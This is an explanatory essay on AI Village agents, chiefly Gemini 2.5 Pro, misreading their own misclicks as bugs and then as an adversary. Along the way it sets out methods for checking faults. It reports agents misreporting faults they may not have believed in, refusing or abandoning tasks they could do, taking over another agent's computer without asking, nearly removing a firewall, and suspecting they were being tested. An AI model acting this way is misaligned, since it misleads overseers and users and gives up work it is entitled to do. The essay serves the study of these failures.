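In the summer of 2025, four agents competed to earn the most from online merchandise shops. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's account of the contest, with corrections by the staff. Gemini wrote that the "Publish" button on Printful, a printing service, didn't respond, and that a painting program called XPaint opened whenever it tried to proceed. Then its home folder, terminal, browser and email seemed to fail.

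Gemini 2.5 Pro published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on a public website. In it, Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment", according to Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, which quotes the text with the date 9 July 2025. The next day, a staff member found that Gemini was misusing the tool for locating items on the screen and clicking in the wrong places. It also tended to fill in forms incorrectly. The staff confirmed one real fault, in the code that connected the agent to its terminal.

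Gemini had also overlooked evidence that things were working. It had emailed the help desk before publishing the plea, but ignored the reply. Gemini had thought its first shop was "a ghost town", but the shop had been open for only about six days by then, going by the staff's dates, and went on to earn $22 from four orders.

The staff's corrections deserve more trust than the surrounding story. In the LessWrong version of *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the staff say they checked this recap because three of four agents had made up much of an earlier one.

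### What a dead button is evidence of

If an agent clicks "Publish" and nothing happens, the button may be broken or the click may have missed it. The agent can't tell which by clicking again in the same way, because the click would fail in either case.

Suppose an agent starts with a 10% chance that the website is broken and a 90% chance that its own aim is off, and that either cause would make every click fail. After ten failed clicks, the chance of a broken website is still 10%. But if the agent writes "bug" in its memory after each failure and treats every entry as doubling the odds of a broken website, those odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9. The agent is then 99% sure that the website is broken, even though the failed clicks gave it no evidence about which cause was right.

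The agent would learn far more from a different kind of attempt, such as selecting the button with the keyboard instead of the mouse. If that succeeds 95% of the time on a working website and 5% of the time on a broken one, a single success lowers the chance that the website is broken from 10% to 0.6%.

Gemini already had a clue that its clicks were missing the button, because a painting program kept opening. A dead button does nothing, while a missed click can land on something else. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a similar case in which Gemini clicked on a chat icon that didn't exist and the calculator opened. The agents named this the "chat-to-calculator bug".

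An agent might suspect that a fault is its own error, an ordinary bug, somebody deliberately blocking it, or part of a test. The table gives a check for each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Check | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Own error or bug | Somebody else clicks the same button on the agent's computer | If it works for them, the agent was probably misclicking |
| Own error or deliberate block | The agent makes the request from the command line, without the mouse | A block on the request should stop this too |
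| Own error or test | The agent marks its recorded click on the screenshot | A misclick lands beside the button, but a planted fault also stops accurate clicks |
| Bug or deliberate block | The agent tries an unrelated request through the same program | A bug will often stop both requests, but a targeted block spares the unrelated one |
| Bug or test | The agent looks for reports from outside users | Other people see a public website's bugs, but not a fault planted on one computer |
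| Deliberate block or test | The agent asks whoever runs the system | From the inside, the two may look identical |

Checks for whether a fault is part of a test are the least reliable, because a tester can imitate any other cause. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the agent's view could be the same in every case. The agent seldom needs to know the cause, though. It can report what it tried and what happened, then act as if the fault were real.

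### From bugs to an adversary

After the T-shirt contest, Gemini kept logging faults. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it appointed itself "Bug Czar" and led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. The Village's director eventually told them their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this and recorded Day 252 of the experiment (9 December 2025) in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation".

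Gemini didn't apply this lesson in a chess tournament. On the last day, it asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs". The staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds, but it withdrew.

Tekofsky, who works on the Village, thinks Gemini's memory file may be part of the cause. During the T-shirt contest, Gemini recorded repeated interface errors there, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. But the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a copy without that memory would have made the same mistake. Researchers could find out by giving the same tasks to several copies with the list of bugs in their memory and several without it.

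It is also unclear whether Gemini ever suspected that its own misclicks were causing the problems. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed reasoning often described problems as simple misclicks, while its chat messages still reported bugs. Gemini may have been reporting faults it didn't believe in. But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning before it is displayed, in which case the remarks about misclicks may not be Gemini's.

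By June 2026, Gemini was blaming the faults on an intelligent adversary in the system, and claimed "irrefutable proof" of it in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto". AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a machine-written summary, counts 58 reports of "systemic hostile attacks" in one week, when Gemini was supposed to be playing a text adventure. Gemini was also trying to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish the manifesto, and believed the adversary was blocking the network connection.

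Gemini's belief had become very hard to disprove. When a web search for firewall tools worked, Gemini decided that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that its more specific query had got past the filter. It treated the successful search as evidence of a blockade, just as it would have treated a failed one. An agent can guard against this by writing down, before a test, which result would count against its theory.

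### The intervention of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini and gave them remote access to its computer, and fifteen models turned up. The staff had told the agents to "remain true to what you think is logical and real", which discouraged them from simply agreeing with Gemini.

AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, by Tekofsky, recounts the agents' conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without asking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro thought it had spotted the adversary and prepared to dismantle its own firewall, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to stop. It then wanted to prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall program abandoned in 2005. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but not to change the firewall's rules, and Opus 4.8 asked the others to wait so that Gemini 2.5 Pro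 could answer.

The firewall episode shows how a false alarm can do harm. If Gemini had removed the firewall, it would have made the computer less safe in response to an attack that wasn't happening.

AI Digest's summary describes the checks that followed:

1. Gemini ran `curl`, which fetches a web page from the command line, and the request succeeded. No mouse was involved, so its aim couldn't affect the result.
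2. It simulated installing a program with `apt-get`, and the simulation finished without network errors.
3. Opus 4.6 looked at the connections that the firewall had blocked. They were incoming ones on ports 21, 22 and 113, which serve file transfer, remote login and user identification. Firewalls routinely block these, and doing so doesn't stop downloads.
4. GPT-5.4 found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally.

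Gemini wrote that the first two results "conclusively" disproved the blockade, and it retracted its theory of an adversary. The second result, a simulated installation, was weaker evidence than Gemini thought, because a simulation normally uses package lists already on the disk and can succeed with the network cable unplugged. The `curl` test did use the network, but a selective block could have let that request through. The best evidence came afterwards, when Gemini's computer installed Java and downloaded Hyphanet, the software the adversary was supposedly blocking, at 8.33 megabytes a second.

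Tekofsky reports that all this took nine minutes. According to the summary, the staff's message came at 16:00 and the tests at 17:04, and the whole change, up to a working Hyphanet site, took about three hours. The nine minutes may cover only the central conversation, or the summary's times may be wrong.

It is unclear how much the tests changed Gemini's mind. Gemini cited them, but more than a dozen agents had also just told it that it was mistaken. If it was deferring to the other agents, it might have done so even if they had been wrong.

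Soon after the retraction, the computer had a real problem. Several agents typed into the same terminal at once, which produced garbled commands such as "2kdir". To an agent reading only its own screen, this could have looked like sabotage. The agents found the cause, which is not among the four in the table, by comparing what each of them had typed.

### What lasted

According to AI Village, the correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at pursuing them. It kept misclicking, and now called the results bugs instead of attacks.

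AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a machine-written profile from November 2026, is less favourable and says the retraction "didn't hold for long". Both accounts could be true if Gemini relapsed after the first week, but the profile gives no date for a relapse. It does describe later, more ordinary false alarms. Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, after misreading the command that lists them. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed.

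Some of Gemini's complaints were justified. Its shell was broken while it was writing a serial novel, so it pasted chapters into the chat for Claude Opus 4.8 to publish, and later its screen went black. An agent that always blamed itself would have missed these faults. The profile criticizes Gemini for blaming its tools before checking and conceding only when somebody showed it the logs.

The intervention corrected Gemini's theory about one network connection, but it didn't change how Gemini clicks or make it routinely test its own clicks before reporting a fault. The harness could partly enforce such testing by rejecting a bug report until the agent has attached the screenshot, marked where it clicked and tried another way to do the same thing.

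### How the belief spread

Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims about broken interfaces made other agents doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz observed that the Claude models, usually the steadiest in the group, gradually stopped attempting tasks they could do. The technical names Gemini gave the faults it reported, such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", may have made its claims more convincing.

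An agent that stops clicking "Publish" because it believes the button is broken can't discover that the button works. Several agents then report a broken website and none has a recent success, even though all the reports may trace back to one agent's misclicks. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general hazard, in which a system stores an early error as an assumption and the error later reappears as apparent corroboration.

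The same thing happened when OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person contact list. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. Each agent spent more than eight hours searching for the list. The agents used models from several companies, but this didn't prevent the error from spreading.

Corrections from staff didn't always help. Kozobarich describes a day the agents spent looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting and cited their logs, which showed only that they had searched. At another point, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

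In August 2026, another agent raised a false alarm, this time about an impersonator. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653) traces the incident through the Village's time-stamped recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed messages between it and several users. One user wanted Opus 4.6 to send all its money to the lender, and Opus 4.5 relayed this request to a second user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused, but Opus 4.5 told only other users about the refusal.

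The next day, Opus 4.5 opened its chat with aydi, saw the request without the refusal, and didn't remember sending it. It concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2, which was responsible for the other agents' wellbeing and had been numbering suspected attempts at manipulation, accepted this explanation. A draft article by three of the agents listed the supposed impersonation as number 66.

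The suspicion had some basis, since someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the day before. But Opus 4.5 could have settled the question by looking up its own actions from that afternoon. GLM-5.2 hadn't looked them up either, so its agreement added no evidence.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents regularly check the facts they rely on against a source outside the group. For faults, this means recording what the agent observed instead of its diagnosis. Another agent can test the note "Clicked at this position at 14:05, and no new page opened", whereas "The Publish button is broken" might lead other agents to avoid the button without testing it.

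These accounts come mostly from the Village's staff and from enthusiasts. Kozobarich and Horwitz call their article "far from a rigorous or scientific document". Outsiders can check what happened against the data the Village has published from more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro's activity. Nobody can tell from the data how the other agents would have behaved without Gemini, because there was no second Village for comparison.

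### Suspecting a test

Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model in the same Village, explained oddities differently. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it suspected it was being tested and believed it was living in a "simulated 2025". They think its distrust of the date contributed to this. A model's training data ends months before people use the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

Tekofsky noticed that, across agents more generally, they occasionally mistook themselves for humans early in 2025, but late in the year they more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. Tekofsky's observation doesn't include counts or show that faults make agents suspect a test. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to run the same task with and without a harmless oddity, such as a wrong clock, and count how often the agent mentions being tested.

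The suspicion can interfere with handling real faults. If an agent decides that a failed payment is part of an exercise, it may not report it, even though a customer may be waiting for the money.

Gemini 3 Pro did run one good check. When the director told the agents that Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, it asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the faults, and the volunteer couldn't. This is the first check in the table, though Kozobarich and Horwitz present it as a refusal to take the director's word. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself. The conclusion was right, but the entry omitted that the director had been right first, which would have been useful to know the next time staff corrected it.

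Gemini 3 Pro's other experiment was less sound. During the chess tournament, it seemed to think that a human was operating its computer and getting slow. Tekofsky recounts in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that it used its tool for requesting a human, asked the person to make a cup of coffee, and returned to the game believing that the interface had sped up. A slow interface often recovers without help, so to test whether the coffee made a difference, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed to see how often the interface sped up without it.
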